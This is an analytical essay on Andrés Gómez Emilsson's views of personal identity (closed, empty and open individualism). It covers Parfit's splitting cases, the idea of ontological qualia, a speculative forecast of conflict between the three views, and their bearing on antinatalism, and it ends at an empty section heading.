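# Andrés Gómez Emilsson on personal identity: closed, empty and open individualism

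## The three views of personal identity and the case against the common-sense one

Personal identity, in philosophy, is the question of what makes someone at one time or place the same individual as someone at another. It has little to do with "identity" in the everyday sense of character or social role. Andrés Gómez Emilsson has written about it since 2015 as part of a wider study of consciousness. They studied psychology at Stanford, and in 2018 they and Michael Edward Johnson founded the Qualia Research Institute, a nonprofit that researches consciousness. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels.)

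In *Ontological Qualia*, on their blog Qualia Computing, Gómez Emilsson asks what would have to be true for a person, anywhere in existence, to be me, so that I am having their experiences, or did, or will. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher behind much of the modern debate, had asked a narrower question about survival, which was under what circumstances I will exist in the future. Gómez Emilsson points out that a full answer to the first question also answers the second, but not the reverse. I could know exactly which person next year will be me and still not know whether the stranger across the street is me now. They suspect that people care mostly about survival because evolution wired us to look after our own future.

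Academic philosophers usually separate the question of what it takes for you to persist through time from the question of how many people there are at any one time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* does. Gómez Emilsson's question covers both, so "there is only one of us" is a possible answer to it.

### Copying and splitting

The word "same" causes a good deal of confusion here because it can mean two things. Parfit illustrates the difference in *The unimportance of identity* with two white billiard balls. They may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because they are not one and the same ball.

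The distinction is harder to apply to people. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines a machine that scans every cell of a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and sends the data to Mars, where a second machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and has the cut from that morning's shave. Readers disagree about whether the traveller has arrived or died. In a later version of the case, a newer scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth, but with a damaged heart and a few days to live, and the traveller talks to the replica over a video link. If one of them is pinched, the other feels nothing. It now seems clear that there are two people, although the replica is exactly as it would have been if the scanner had destroyed the original.

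Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, takes a harder case from the philosopher David Wiggins, in which no original remains. Surgeons divide your brain and put each half into a new body. The two people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, both have your character and seem to remember your life. People have survived the loss of half a brain, so either half alone would apparently have been enough to keep you going. Against the answer that you did not survive, Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" If you are only one of them, nothing makes you Lefty rather than Righty. And you cannot be numerically identical to both, because Lefty and Righty would then be the same person, yet they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met.

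### Closed, empty and open individualism

Gómez Emilsson took the terms for the three views from the philosopher Daniel Kolak. In *I Am You* (2004), Kolak argued that the borders between us, such as those of body, place and memory, are real but do not divide one person from another. "Closed" and "open" refer to whether identity stops at these borders.

Closed individualism is the common-sense view that you are one subject, distinct from others. Gómez Emilsson sets two conditions for the view: there is at most one instance of you at any given time, and you continue to exist from moment to moment. In its usual form, you begin at birth and end at death, but people who believe in an immortal soul are normally closed individualists too.

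Empty individualism is the view that you exist only as a single moment of experience, and that each later moment is a different subject. Gómez Emilsson counts David Hume, Parfit, the philosopher David Pearce and some branches of Buddhism among its adherents. Kolak used the term more loosely, to mean only that no persons last through time in the sense we ordinarily suppose. Parfit fits Kolak's version much better, because he held that people exist and last through time, but that their lasting consists only in facts about brains, bodies and connected mental events.

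Open individualism is the view that there is only one subject of experience, who is everyone at all times. This subject is not a human being with a name and a biography. Edralis, in *Awareness Monism (9/11)*, a detailed account of Kolak's book, compares it to an actor who wears each personality as a mask but has no face underneath. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff had reached much the same position earlier, arguing in *One Self* (1990) that there is only one person in all conscious life. He called the position "universalism", which Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* treats as another name for open individualism.

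In the splitting case, the two conditions for closed individualism conflict. If you continue to exist, you must be Lefty or Righty. If there is at most one of you at a time, you cannot be both, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. An open individualist avoids this conflict by denying that Lefty and Righty are two subjects. An empty individualist denies that you are either of them, and would also deny that you are the person who wakes up after an ordinary night's sleep. On Qualia Computing, Gómez Emilsson recalls thinking through cases like this and concluding that anyone who accepts existing from one moment to the next must also accept being all of consciousness.

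That last step is a long one, because Lefty and Righty share a past, unlike you and a stranger. To get from their case to yours, an open individualist has to show that no difference separates subjects. Kolak considers the candidate differences one at a time, but in *Identity borders* (Kolak, 2004), a chapter of the same book, he concludes only that the borders are "not necessarily" boundaries between persons. Open individualism could therefore be true, but it does not follow that the borders never separate persons.

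### The over-fitting argument

Nearly everyone finds it obvious that they will wake up tomorrow in their own body. Gómez Emilsson, in *Open Individualism and Antinatalism*, asks for the reason. A closed individualist needs an identity carrier, something that links you to tomorrow's person and to nobody else. Memory is a natural choice, since the person who wakes up in your bed will be the only one with access to your memories. Gómez Emilsson raises four objections:

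- Remembering is constructive, so each time you recall an event you recall it slightly differently.
- Memory is unreliable. It fails on demand and is sometimes false.
- If somebody copied all your memories into another person, it is unclear whether that person would become you.
- If you swapped memories with someone a few at a time, it is unclear how many it would take to make you a different person.

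These objections are not equally strong. Inexact recall shows that memory is imperfect evidence of who did what, which is a separate question from what makes someone the same person. A court may identify a burglar by fingerprints, but nobody thinks that having the same fingerprints is what makes someone the same person. A defender of the memory view can also say that a rough link is enough. Copying and swapping are stronger objections, because in those cases we can know every fact about the memories and still not know who is who.

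The history of the memory rule supports Gómez Emilsson better than their own short list does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an early objection in which a middle-aged lawyer remembers being fined as a student, and in old age remembers her career but nothing of her youth. By the memory rule, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman is not the student, which is impossible. Philosophers therefore allowed indirect links through chains of overlapping memories. But these chains don't include you in dreamless sleep, so the amended rule implied that the person sleeping dreamlessly in your bed last night was someone else. Philosophers then replaced memory with causal dependence among all kinds of mental states, including the beliefs you keep while asleep. That rule makes you both Lefty and Righty, the two people who each get half of your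 brain. The usual repair is to add that you survive only if nobody else has an equal claim to be you, which means you live if the surgeons save only one half of your brain but die if they save both.

Gómez Emilsson likens this patching to over-fitting, in which a statistical model is adjusted so much that it fits the noise in the data and misses the underlying pattern. They think this leaves only a set of conventions for deciding who is who for practical purposes. They say the same happens with other carriers of identity, and name causality and shared matter, but don't work through them. The splitting case is already a problem for causality, since Lefty and Righty are equally the effects of you.

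Zuboff uses a thought experiment to test whether the matter in your brain determines where you are. A scientist places your brain beside an exact duplicate, gives both the same stimulation, and exchanges a quarter of one for the matching quarter of the other. Surely you stay where you are, and the same goes when the scientist exchanges the second, third and fourth quarters. By then all the matter has changed places, just as if the scientist had picked up the two brains and swapped them, in which case we would say that you had moved. Zuboff finds it implausible that a difference in history alone could decide where you are.

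By contrast, Gómez Emilsson says that identity is well-defined for every being in the universe if all are the same or all are different. Open individualism meets this condition, but empty individualism meets it only in its strict version. Parfit, whom Gómez Emilsson classes as an empty individualist, thought that questions of identity sometimes have no answer. Even the strict version needs a rule for where one moment stops and the next starts. This rule matters if a moment of experience has some thickness in time, as Gómez Emilsson told a reader of the 2015 essay in 2024.

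### Replies to the argument

An answer can be definite without being true. If we declared that all mountains are one mountain, we would no longer have to ask where Everest stops and Lhotse begins, but we would have learned nothing about mountains. Everest is a different mountain from Kilimanjaro even though it has no sharp edge. Parfit makes a similar point about nations. There may be no answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066, and this puzzles no one. Nor does anyone conclude that there is only one nation, or that a new one appears every second.

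Gómez Emilsson could reply that experience is different. If somebody will be in pain tomorrow, it seems that either I will feel it or I won't, and no convention could settle which. Parfit set out to undermine this belief, though he admitted he could not disprove it. The over-fitting argument depends heavily on it. Each unclear case is a problem for closed individualism if there must be a fact that the rule has missed, but without that belief the unclear cases are no worse than those about nations.

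Parfit (1993) still took identity to be indeterminate when a person divides, but thought that this hardly matters, because your relation to each of the resulting people, Lefty and Righty, contains everything you would want from ordinary survival. He thought that regarding division as death would be like refusing a drug that doubles your lifespan, except that the extra years run side by side. Kolak agrees that what matters survives the split, but holds that what matters is identity, and so concludes that identity survives and one person can be in two places. To show that psychology is not what matters, Kolak imagines a virus that wipes out your memories and personality, builds new ones, and then causes intense pain. Kolak would fear the pain, not death. Edralis suspects that the two mostly disagree about words, since by "person" Parfit means a human being with a psychology and Kolak means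 a bare subject. That seems right about the word, but it leaves open whether Kolak's subject exists, and Parfit thought we had no need of one.

The animalist reply does not rely on memory. Animalists hold that each of us is a living human organism, which lasts as long as its biological life goes on. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, calls the theory currently influential, but Gómez Emilsson does not include organisms in his list of carriers. None of the four objections applies to it. If your memories were copied into someone else, there would still be two animals, each where it was. The theory also fits our judgements in every actual case of survival or death, and animalists can say that you were once a foetus, which had no memories to pass on.

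If surgeons moved your whole brain into another body, most people think you would go with it, but most animalists have to say that you would stay behind without a brain. Organisms also have unclear boundaries, for instance when an embryo splits into twins, so an animalist needs the reply from vagueness too, but only for a few odd cases.

Some philosophers would reject the demand for a carrier. Anticriterialists such as Trenton Merricks hold that people persist through time but that there is no informative rule for when they do. On this view, memory and bodily continuity are good evidence that someone has persisted, but they don't guarantee it. If anticriterialists are right, we should expect a long run of failed rules.

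### The charge of triviality

Gómez Emilsson concedes that critics may call "all the same" and "all different" trivial, "perhaps even just definitional", but replies that closed individualism looks arbitrary enough to question, and that anyone who questions it may reasonably begin with the simplest alternatives. This is a fair defence of investigating the two views, but it gives little reason to believe either. Gómez Emilsson adds that the views make other problems easier, much as the conservation of energy does in physics. A student can find how fast a dropped object lands by working through the equations of motion or, more easily, by setting the potential energy lost equal to the kinetic energy gained, *mgh* = ½*mv*², to get *v* = √(2*gh*). Anyone can check the result of either method by measuring the speed, and Gómez Emilsson accepts that philosophy has to do without that kind of test.

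The over-fitting argument also gives no reason to prefer one of the two alternatives over the other, since both are equally simple. Zuboff has an argument that, if it works, favours open individualism. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm cell out of some 200 million reached the egg first, and every one of your ancestors needed the same luck. If any conscious being would have been you, no luck was needed. Zuboff compares this to finding a thousand coins on the floor, all heads up. That result has a 1 in 2^1000 chance if the coins are fair and is certain if they are double-headed, so you should conclude that they are double-headed.

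The comparison assumes that you were entered in the draw beforehand. An animalist can answer that "you" just refers to whichever organism is reading this, and that if another sperm had won, nobody would have been left out. Zuboff responds that the winning combination was special for you whether or not it ever came about. But that treats you as having a stake in the outcome before you existed, which an animalist has no reason to accept.

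## The 2015 essay on ontological qualia and its forecast of conflict

People rarely give up their deepest intuitions about who they are, even when they can't answer the arguments against them. In *Ontological Qualia*, a 2015 essay published on Qualia Computing, Gómez Emilsson attributes this to how beliefs feel, and distinguishes three layers of feeling.

The most basic layer is emotional. We anticipate, want and fear things, and these emotions respond mainly to what is vivid and near. Most young people believe they will one day be old, and that the old person will really be them, yet they do little for that person. We also have what Gómez Emilsson calls propositional qualia, the way it feels to hold a belief or to reason about what might happen. These change constantly as we think. Ontological qualia, the way beliefs about reality, the self and consciousness feel from the inside, change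 much less often. His example of such a change is a lifelong atheist and materialist who takes a strong psychedelic and suddenly feels that everything is one.

Gómez Emilsson claims that a person's stated view of personal identity is propositional, but that their ontological qualia influence which view they find believable. Two people could agree about every step of the Lefty and Righty case and still reach different views.

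Gómez Emilsson admits that it is controversial to say thoughts have a feel of their own. A sceptic would say that when you think about being eighty, you experience only some inner speech, perhaps an image of a wrinkled hand, and a mood. The claim about ontological qualia also risks being circular. If the only sign that someone has "open individualist" qualia is that they find open individualism believable, the qualia don't explain the belief. To explain it, they would have to show up somewhere else too, such as in experiences that come before the belief.

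A little evidence supports this. Diebels (2016), in *Psychological and Interpersonal Implications of Believing that Everything is One*, asked 328 online workers and 142 students whether they had ever perceived everything as one. About half of those who had this experience said they had not believed in oneness beforehand. The rest had, so the belief may also prepare people for the experience.

### Gómez Emilsson's own changes of view

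The essay's main evidence is Gómez Emilsson's own history. As a child they were a closed individualist with a severe fear of death. At 16 they had a mystical experience in which they seemed to be an ocean of being, present in everyone, and their separate body seemed an illusion. They took this as showing that identity could work differently, not as proof that it does. They became an open individualist after thinking through cases of splitting and fusion, and their fear of death largely went away.

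At 21, Gómez Emilsson began talking with David Pearce and came to think the case for empty individualism was somewhat stronger. In Qualia Computing's *One for All and All for One* (2019), Pearce says his ethical sympathies are with open individualism, but he can't see how it could be true. He thinks it might just be defensible if we were electrons, but sentient beings are qualitatively as well as numerically different. He adds that a person doesn't stay the same for long either, since a typical brain protein has a half-life of about two weeks. The protein argument is weaker than it looks, because animalists already accept that an organism survives the replacement of its matter.

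By 2015 Gómez Emilsson was undecided. Each of the three views could feel right to them, depending on their mood, empathy and brain chemistry. This fits the claim that feelings shape belief, although it is the testimony of one person with an unusual interest in philosophy. It also gives us a reason to distrust these feelings as evidence, since a change of mood can change which view seems true.

### Why a belief about the self feels good or bad

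Not long before writing the essay, Gómez Emilsson became completely certain of empty individualism for a time, which they describe as one of the worst experiences of their life. They had combined the view with eternalism, on which past, present and future are equally real, so a moment of suffering seemed trapped in its place forever. They took the strength of their reaction as a hint that ontological qualia and valence (how good or bad an experience feels) are deeply connected. The essay offers two hypotheses about this connection.

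One explanation is that our brains add the valence. Evolution gave us emotions that keep us alive, and these emotions attach to any belief that bears on survival, so it feels good to think that you will live on in some form and dreadful to think that you exist only for this moment. A mind with a different design, such as an artificial brain or a genetically altered descendant of ours, might hold the same belief without distress. If people learned to separate beliefs from their valence, choosing a view of identity might become a matter of taste.

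The other hypothesis is that valence is intrinsic to the belief, so some views of reality are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves. In that case, a differently built mind that truly had the ontological qualia of empty individualism would suffer from them as well. People who could choose their qualia would drift towards whichever view felt best. Gómez Emilsson suggests that this might be open individualism, which would spread because it felt good, whether or not it was true.

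One way to test whether valence is intrinsic to an ontological quale is to look for the same belief with the opposite feeling. The science writer John Horgan describes a likely case in Scientific American's *Don't Make Me One with Everything*. During a psychedelic trip in 1981, Horgan seemed to become the only conscious being in existence. The trip started well, then turned into excruciating loneliness and fear. If his belief stayed the same while its valence reversed, the valence was not intrinsic. A defender of intrinsic valence can reply that being alone at the end of time is a different ontological quale from being an ocean that everyone shares, even if people describe both as "there is only one subject". But this reply would work against nearly any counterexample unless we could identify an ontological quale without asking how pleasant it was.

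In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson*, Gómez Emilsson says they used to think personal identity was closely tied to hedonic tone but now see the two as "much more dissociated". They still think that people in a very low mood lean towards empty individualism, and that new open individualists often feel much happier for a while because they fear death less. But Gómez Emilsson no longer expects open individualism to improve wellbeing reliably, since anyone who takes it seriously has to accept that they are also the pigs in factory farms. In 2015 Gómez Emilsson had suggested learning to induce the feeling of open individualism as an antidepressant. By 2020 they wanted people to have greater happiness and mental stability to go with the belief, so that they could face its implications "without going crazy".

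Larger samples show a similar pattern. In *Development and psychometric evaluation of the Oneness Experience Scale*, people who reported more oneness tended to be less neurotic, with an average correlation of −0.30. According to Neuroscience News' *People With a Sense of Oneness Experience Greater Life Satisfaction*, Laura Marie Edinger-Schons surveyed nearly 75,000 people in Germany and found that those who believed in oneness were more satisfied with life, even after allowing for religion. These results can't show whether the valence comes from the belief or from the brain's response to it. Oneness with nature or a divine principle is also a much looser idea than open individualism.

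### Mereological nihilism

Gómez Emilsson escaped their distress in 2015 by supposing that mereological nihilism, the view that nothing has parts, is false. On this view, there are no tables, only simple things arranged like a table, and putting A next to B never creates a third thing, AB.

The idea that nothing has parts leads quickly to empty individualism. A lifetime would have moments as its parts, so there would be no lifetimes, and no subject who lives through one. A single moment could exist only if it had no parts itself. Gómez Emilsson thinks each moment is a true unit, because you experience sights and sounds together and not one at a time. On this view, the world consists of separate moments.

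The essay lists four ways to deny nihilism:

- Simple things might combine into a new simple thing, which philosophers call strong emergence.
- There might be no true boundaries between minds. Gómez Emilsson pictures walls that are very steep but never quite vertical, so that everything is one being, as open individualists believe.
- Everything might be divisible without end (philosophers call such stuff "gunk"), leaving no unit except the whole of reality.
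- Being and non-being might both be illusions, an idea that Gómez Emilsson concedes is "far out".

Gómez Emilsson wrote that denying nihilism makes empty individualism impossible, but denying it only removes one reason for holding the view. You can believe in tables and armies and still think that a subject lasts only a moment. Particles could form a momentary subject through strong emergence as easily as a lasting one. The relief that Gómez Emilsson felt doesn't show that nihilism is false either, and they allowed that it might have come from their survival emotions.

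On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Gómez Emilsson later rejected the version of nihilism in which only fundamental particles exist. They pointed out that diagrams of which atom bonds to which give wrong predictions for some molecules, so chemists have to consider all the electrons and nuclei at once. A nihilist could reply that this shows only how intricately particles interact, and Gómez Emilsson agrees that the ordinary equation of quantum mechanics still governs the whole molecule. Gómez Emilsson continued to regard each moment of experience as a separate unit of reality, and so kept the main idea behind empty individualism.

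### Whether a feeling of oneness is evidence

Many people come to open individualism through an experience like Gómez Emilsson's at 16. Roger Thisdell, in *God and Open Individualism*, a reply to a question from Gómez Emilsson, objects that such people mistake exact likeness for being one and the same. At one stage of meditation practice, Thisdell began to identify with awareness itself, which seemed to contain none of Thisdell's beliefs or memories and to be present in everyone's experience. But Thisdell could not rule out that each creature has its own awareness and that these are exactly alike, as the two white billiard balls are in Parfit's example.

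At a later stage Thisdell felt identical to everything in view, including the trees and the sky. Thisdell admits to then making "an unfounded leap" to "I am everything", including what Thisdell was not aware of. The argument was roughly that the bare sense of "I" has only one ingredient, so it must feel the same in every being that has it. On this reasoning, if the universe is aware of itself, its sense of "I" is the same as Thisdell's, and so Thisdell is God. Thisdell warns that "profundity does not equate to truth" and does not defend the argument.

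Thisdell adds the complication that without time and space, exactly similar things would be one thing, because nothing would make them two. In the moment of revelation, Thisdell was no longer attending to time and space, which explains why the leap from being alike to being one feels so natural. But a person who stops attending to space is still in it. Two people in identical dark, silent rooms are still two people, even if they lose all sense of where they are.

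The conviction of having discovered something may be part of the experience of oneness. For *Understanding the Nature of Oneness Experience in Meditators Using Collective Intelligence Methods*, researchers asked seven meditators how they saw themselves as oneness, and then which aspects of the experience enhanced others. The group identified a sense "that the core character of things has been revealed" as the root of the others. The sample is tiny, but if the group is right, people would feel they had gained an insight whether or not they had.

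On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020, Gómez Emilsson took a similar line, separating what identity really is from how it feels and saying that a mystical experience may change only the feeling. They called felt identity a "parameter" of the model of the world that each brain creates, meaning a variable setting with advantages and drawbacks at each value. In a guided meditation from the Qualia Research Institute, listeners try out each view "regardless of the metaphysical veracity", according to the notes to the institute's *Goldilocks Zone of Oneness*.

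Gómez Emilsson also says that evidence has to agree with one theory and disagree with another, and that felt continuity fails this test because it fits all three views. You feel that you have lasted from a second ago until now, but a subject who existed only for this moment could have the illusion of having done so.

By the same test, felt oneness does not favour open individualism, because a closed individualist who thinks the brain constructs our sense of self would expect a drug or long meditation to be able to switch it off. The experience does weaken the argument that closed individualism must be true because it feels true, since that feeling is so easy to change. Gómez Emilsson was not entirely consistent about how far this goes, and early in the conversation doubted that felt identity could ever represent something true, but later hoped to bring it into line with the facts.

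### "Personal Identity Wars"

The essay ends with a partly tongue-in-cheek forecast about a future in which people can change their ontological qualia at will. Gómez Emilsson expects holders of the three views to compete because they would want different things.

Closed individualists would still mind dying even if technology made everyone blissful, because they would not be there to enjoy it. Those who think survival depends on keeping enough of their memories would also refuse any radical change to their consciousness, because it might kill them.

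Empty individualists would care little about who gets to have which experience, and would probably lack the motivation to preserve themselves. Gómez Emilsson makes an exception for "Type Empty Individualism", whose holders believe that they exist in every perfect copy of themselves. If they valued their own existence, they might want to turn all the matter in the universe into such copies. They would then be close to what Gómez Emilsson later called a pure replicator, a system that uses all its resources to copy itself. They deliberately treat being exactly alike as being one and the same, a step that Thisdell rejects.

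Open individualists would not mind whether their own bodies survived as long as sentient beings in general were in blissful, wise or novel states. They would experiment freely with consciousness and ally with everybody. Gómez Emilsson thinks this would give them a decisive advantage, and that clever closed individualists would foresee this and might start a preventive war. The essay leaves open whether empty individualists would join them or call for the annihilation of reality.

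In an example Gómez Emilsson gave in 2020, a machine offers you a new copy of yourself in exchange for a year of your life, and you want to be as happy as you can. By the logic of the forecast, a closed individualist would lose a year and gain nothing, because the copy's happiness would belong to somebody else. An open individualist would lose a year but gain a whole extra life. An ordinary empty individualist would have no selfish reason to accept or refuse, because neither the lost year nor the copy's life would have been theirs. A type empty individualist would exist in the copy only while the copy and the original remained exactly alike, which might be less than a second.

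The forecast assumes that people care about whoever they believe themselves to be. But the young people in Gómez Emilsson's example believe that they will be old and neglect their old age anyway. An open individualist could also be sure that they and a stranger in pain are the same person, yet feel no urgency about the pain. According to the essay, the belief would have to affect people's emotions before it changed what they did.

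### Belief in oneness and concern for others

Diebels and Leary (2019) studied a similar question in *The psychological implications of believing that everything is one*. In two studies, they found that people who believed in oneness felt more connected to humanity and nature and had values that focused more on other people's welfare, but were no less focused on themselves. The studies appear to be the first two in Diebels's dissertation, which has the details.

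In one, 216 American online workers rated how easy they found it to believe six statements, such as "The same basic essence permeates everything that exists." They also chose pairs of more or less overlapping circles to show how connected they felt to various people and things. Belief in oneness had a correlation of 0.45 with feeling connected to distant people, such as a stranger on a bus, and only 0.20 with feeling connected to friends and family. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

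In the other study, with 294 people, Diebels found that the belief had a correlation of 0.41 with valuing the welfare of all people and nature, and 0.23 with valuing the welfare of people one sees often. It was unrelated to selfishness. Asked how much they would give to charity from a hypothetical salary of $50,000, believers said about $1,890 a year on average and non-believers about $1,700, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asked to divide up a hypothetical $50,000 windfall, believers gave 15% to charity and non-believers 8%, a difference that just missed the study's threshold for significance.

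These correlations don't show that the belief produces the concern, since caring people may find oneness appealing, or people may pick up both from a spiritual tradition. The six statements are also a poor match for open individualism, because a closed individualist who thinks that physics describes everything could agree that everything consists of the same basic substance.

In Scientific American's *What Would Happen If Everyone Truly Believed Everything Is One?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman wondered what would happen if schools trained all students to believe in a shared humanity. Diebels had already tried something similar on a small scale. She randomly assigned 475 adults to five groups. Three groups read a short passage about the oneness of everything, of living things or of humanity, one read about the importance of art, and one read nothing. A direct comparison of the five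 groups found no significant difference in belief in oneness.

Differences did appear once she adjusted for how much people agreed with their passage. Readers of the oneness passages found oneness easier to believe than readers of the art passage did, and felt more connected to strangers and even to murderers. But people rated their agreement after reading, and agreed much more with the art passage, so the adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Even with the adjustment, the passages had no significant effect on willingness to donate. A few paragraphs may be too weak to change anyone's ontological qualia, so the experiment leaves Gómez Emilsson's forecast largely untested.

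### Trust and the problem of faking

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Gómez Emilsson returned to the cooperative advantage of open individualists and called open individualism a powerful Schelling point. A Schelling point, or focal point, is something people can converge on without negotiating. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. Gómez Emilsson argued that if you are convinced somebody is an open individualist, you have reason to trust them, and that societies with high trust do better.

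A simple game shows both the appeal and the danger of open individualism. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A selfish player does better by cheating whatever the other does. An open individualist who counts both scores as their own compares totals, and cooperating gives 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator and 5 rather than 2 against a cheat. So the open individualist always cooperates, and a selfish player who knows this can take 5 points every time. Over many rounds, open individualists would have reason to exclude cheats to protect the total, but they would first have to recognise them.

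Gómez Emilsson acknowledged this problem. A small group could fake whatever test an open individualist society used to admit members, take over the society from within and set up a dictatorship. It would not be enough to admit only people who had shared a profound drug experience or a deep state of meditation, because some people are resistant to those states and could pretend to enter them. A questionnaire like Diebels's would be even easier to fake.

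A test of this kind could do harm even if everyone were sincere. Horgan cites Diana Alstad and Joel Kramer's argument that traditions preaching oneness tend to become hierarchies, because they credit certain teachers with experiencing it more fully than others and expect followers to surrender to them. A society that trusted people according to how deeply they felt their oneness would risk becoming hierarchical in the same way.

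Gómez Emilsson also conceded that open individualists would need to agree about what is valuable as well as about what exists. Two of them could accept that they are the same subject and still want different futures for it, or disagree about whether animals are conscious. Gómez Emilsson reported not yet having seen a credible solution to the problem of the fakers.

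## How the three views change the weighing of suffering, 2018 to 2020

In 2015 Gómez Emilsson tried to predict what people would want if they held each view of identity. *Open Individualism and Antinatalism* considers what they ought to want. The essay first appeared on Gómez Emilsson's blog in July 2018, and the Qualia Research Institute's version is dated 23 July. A later PDF contains the same argument, with references from as late as June 2020.

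Antinatalism is the view that it is better not to be born, or wrong to bring new beings into existence. Gómez Emilsson took it seriously but thought the case for it depended on who suffers. Gómez Emilsson had been undecided about personal identity in 2015, but had since come to suspect that open individualism and eternalism were both true.

### One life of 20 years or two lives of 10

The philosopher David Benatar defends antinatalism with an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out on it. Never being born would therefore spare you pain without depriving you of anything. Gómez Emilsson replies that this argument assumes closed individualism, because it treats people as beings who last for a lifetime and might never have existed. He asks how different two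 possible people have to be to count as two, and how many there would be if they merged.

To show how much the assumption matters, Gómez Emilsson imagines that you control a simulated world with conscious inhabitants. You can give A 20 years of life and never create B, or create both and give them 10 years each. A and B differ only in trivial ways, such as how much they like blue, and on average their suffering and enjoyment are equally intense.

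Both options contain 20 years of experience. A closed individualist counts one subject if A lives alone and two if B also exists. An empty individualist counts each moment as a subject, so if a year contains *N* moments, both options have 20*N* subjects. An open individualist counts one subject in both. Gómez Emilsson concludes that an empty individualist would see no moral difference between the options, while a closed individualist would rightly see a huge one. Gómez Emilsson suggests that God would think much harder about creating a person who will live for 70 years than about giving an old angel another million years.

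Neither conclusion follows from the count alone. An empty individualist who calls the options equal also has to assume that only the sum of experience matters, not how moments are grouped into lives. Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*, doubts that a good life is just a string of good years, because he thinks the value of a life doesn't in general depend on the amount of momentary well-being in it. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, describes one way this could be true. A life that runs from misfortune to success might be better than one that runs the other way, even if both contain the same goods and evils. Twenty years leave more room for such a story than ten. An empty individualist could answer that nobody lasts long enough to benefit from the story. But someone who thinks a pattern can be valuable in itself, as a melody is, could accept empty individualism and still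 prefer one of the options.

A closed individualist who thinks that only the sum matters would also call the options equal, despite counting two subjects in one of them. The disagreement in the example therefore comes from a claim about value that Gómez Emilsson doesn't state.

Benatar's asymmetry also fits empty individualism better than Gómez Emilsson allows. Gómez Emilsson says that under this view it makes no sense to say that someone has been brought into existence, yet also describes brains as machines that can create beings whose entire existence is terrible. The asymmetry applies well to such beings. It is good if a painful moment never happens, and if a pleasant moment never happens, there is no subject who misses it. The asymmetry is harder to defend under open individualism, because the one subject already exists and could always miss out on a pleasure.

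### A moment of agony as a whole existence

Gómez Emilsson thinks the strongest case for antinatalism comes from empty individualism. When a kidney stone causes an hour of agony, a closed individualist sees an unlucky person who will have better days. An empty individualist sees a long series of subjects who exist only in agony. The better days belong to other subjects, so there is no way to "make it up to someone". He thinks antinatalism deserves careful attention even if empty individualism is only possibly true.

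On the Future of Life Institute podcast in January 2020, they applied the same reasoning to negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering takes priority over creating happiness. They had a "strong intuition" that this view could be defended well if empty individualism were true.

But under empty individualism, a moment of delight is also a being's whole existence, so if agony is worse for filling an entire existence, delight should be better for the same reason. The view also implies that nobody ever suffers for an hour, a consolation Gómez Emilsson doesn't mention. Each subject may seem to remember a long ordeal but lives through only an instant of it. Dividing an hour of pain among many subjects doesn't change the total amount, so the claim that the division makes things worse needs a further argument.

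The combination of empty individualism and eternalism had already distressed Gómez Emilsson in 2015. In the essay they call it "the stuff of nightmares" and compare each moment of agony to an insect in amber. Pearce's essay *Suffering in the Multiverse* had drawn the still bleaker conclusion that if quantum mechanics implies many branches of reality, then vast regions of suffering lie beyond anyone's help. Gómez Emilsson's response was to "hope for the best, plan for the worst", since a person paralysed by horror can't prevent future suffering.

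People can still prevent suffering if the future already exists, because what they do today is one of the causes of what tomorrow contains. On the podcast, Gómez Emilsson said that you can no more modify a moment than you can modify the number five. That is true of any moment that exists, but preventing pain doesn't require modifying one. If you take a painkiller, the painless evening that follows was always part of the future, and it was there because you took the pill. Pearce advised that it is usually best to think of the future as open.

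### One subject who bears everything

Under open individualism, the suffering in the world is yours, including that of pigs in factory farms, and so is the happiness. Gómez Emilsson suggested on the podcast that someone who identified with consciousness as a whole might accept some terrible suffering in return for "something much, much better in the future", such as planet-sized minds in constant ecstasy. They admitted that this would sound insane to anyone in the middle of a cluster headache, one of the most painful conditions known.

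Pearce used the pigs to argue that we should change our behaviour now. In his December 2019 reply on Qualia Computing, he wrote that, for an open individualist, the pig in your bacon sandwich "is really you", so choosing a veggie burger is a matter of self-interest as well as decency. Lucas Perry, the podcast's host, said he was moved by the thought that he might die and wake up as a cow ten billion times. Gómez Emilsson thought this made sense and mentioned *You Are Them*, a book by Magnus Vinding that argues for veganism in a similar way.

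Pearce doesn't believe that the pig is you, but he thinks people would be more civilised if most of them were open individualists. He thinks empty individualism is true, but that it encourages fecklessness and impossibly demanding altruism. He still expects closed individualists to do most of the work, because people with big egos get things done: "Benevolent egomaniacs will most likely save the world." These reasons for wanting people to hold a belief don't make it more likely to be true.

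Some of the most striking claims in the antinatalism essay come from two long Reddit quotations, which Gómez Emilsson says motivated the essay. In a March 2017 post, the user CrumbledFingers compares consciousness to a lone reader in a library who lives through each book in turn. CrumbledFingers argues that if a life leaves no trace on the reader, three people suffering is not substantially different from three thousand suffering.

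This doesn't follow. Suppose you had to have either three agonising operations or three thousand, and a drug would wipe your memory after each one. No trace would remain in either case, but you would still have good reason to choose three. Gómez Emilsson doesn't endorse the claim, and their goal of abolishing as much suffering as possible would make little sense if the amount didn't matter.

The other quotation is a comment of unclear authorship. The 2018 versions credit it to CrumbledFingers as well. In the later PDF, Gómez Emilsson credits it to a user called Thestartofending, but still introduces both passages as the work of one author. The commenter thinks that having children is wrong even if open individualism is true, because nearly everyone born will wrongly believe that death is the end of them and suffer from the fear of it. The commenter hopes that intelligent life will either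 die out or learn to connect nervous systems, which would show the connected minds that they had always been one subject.

### The interrupted meal

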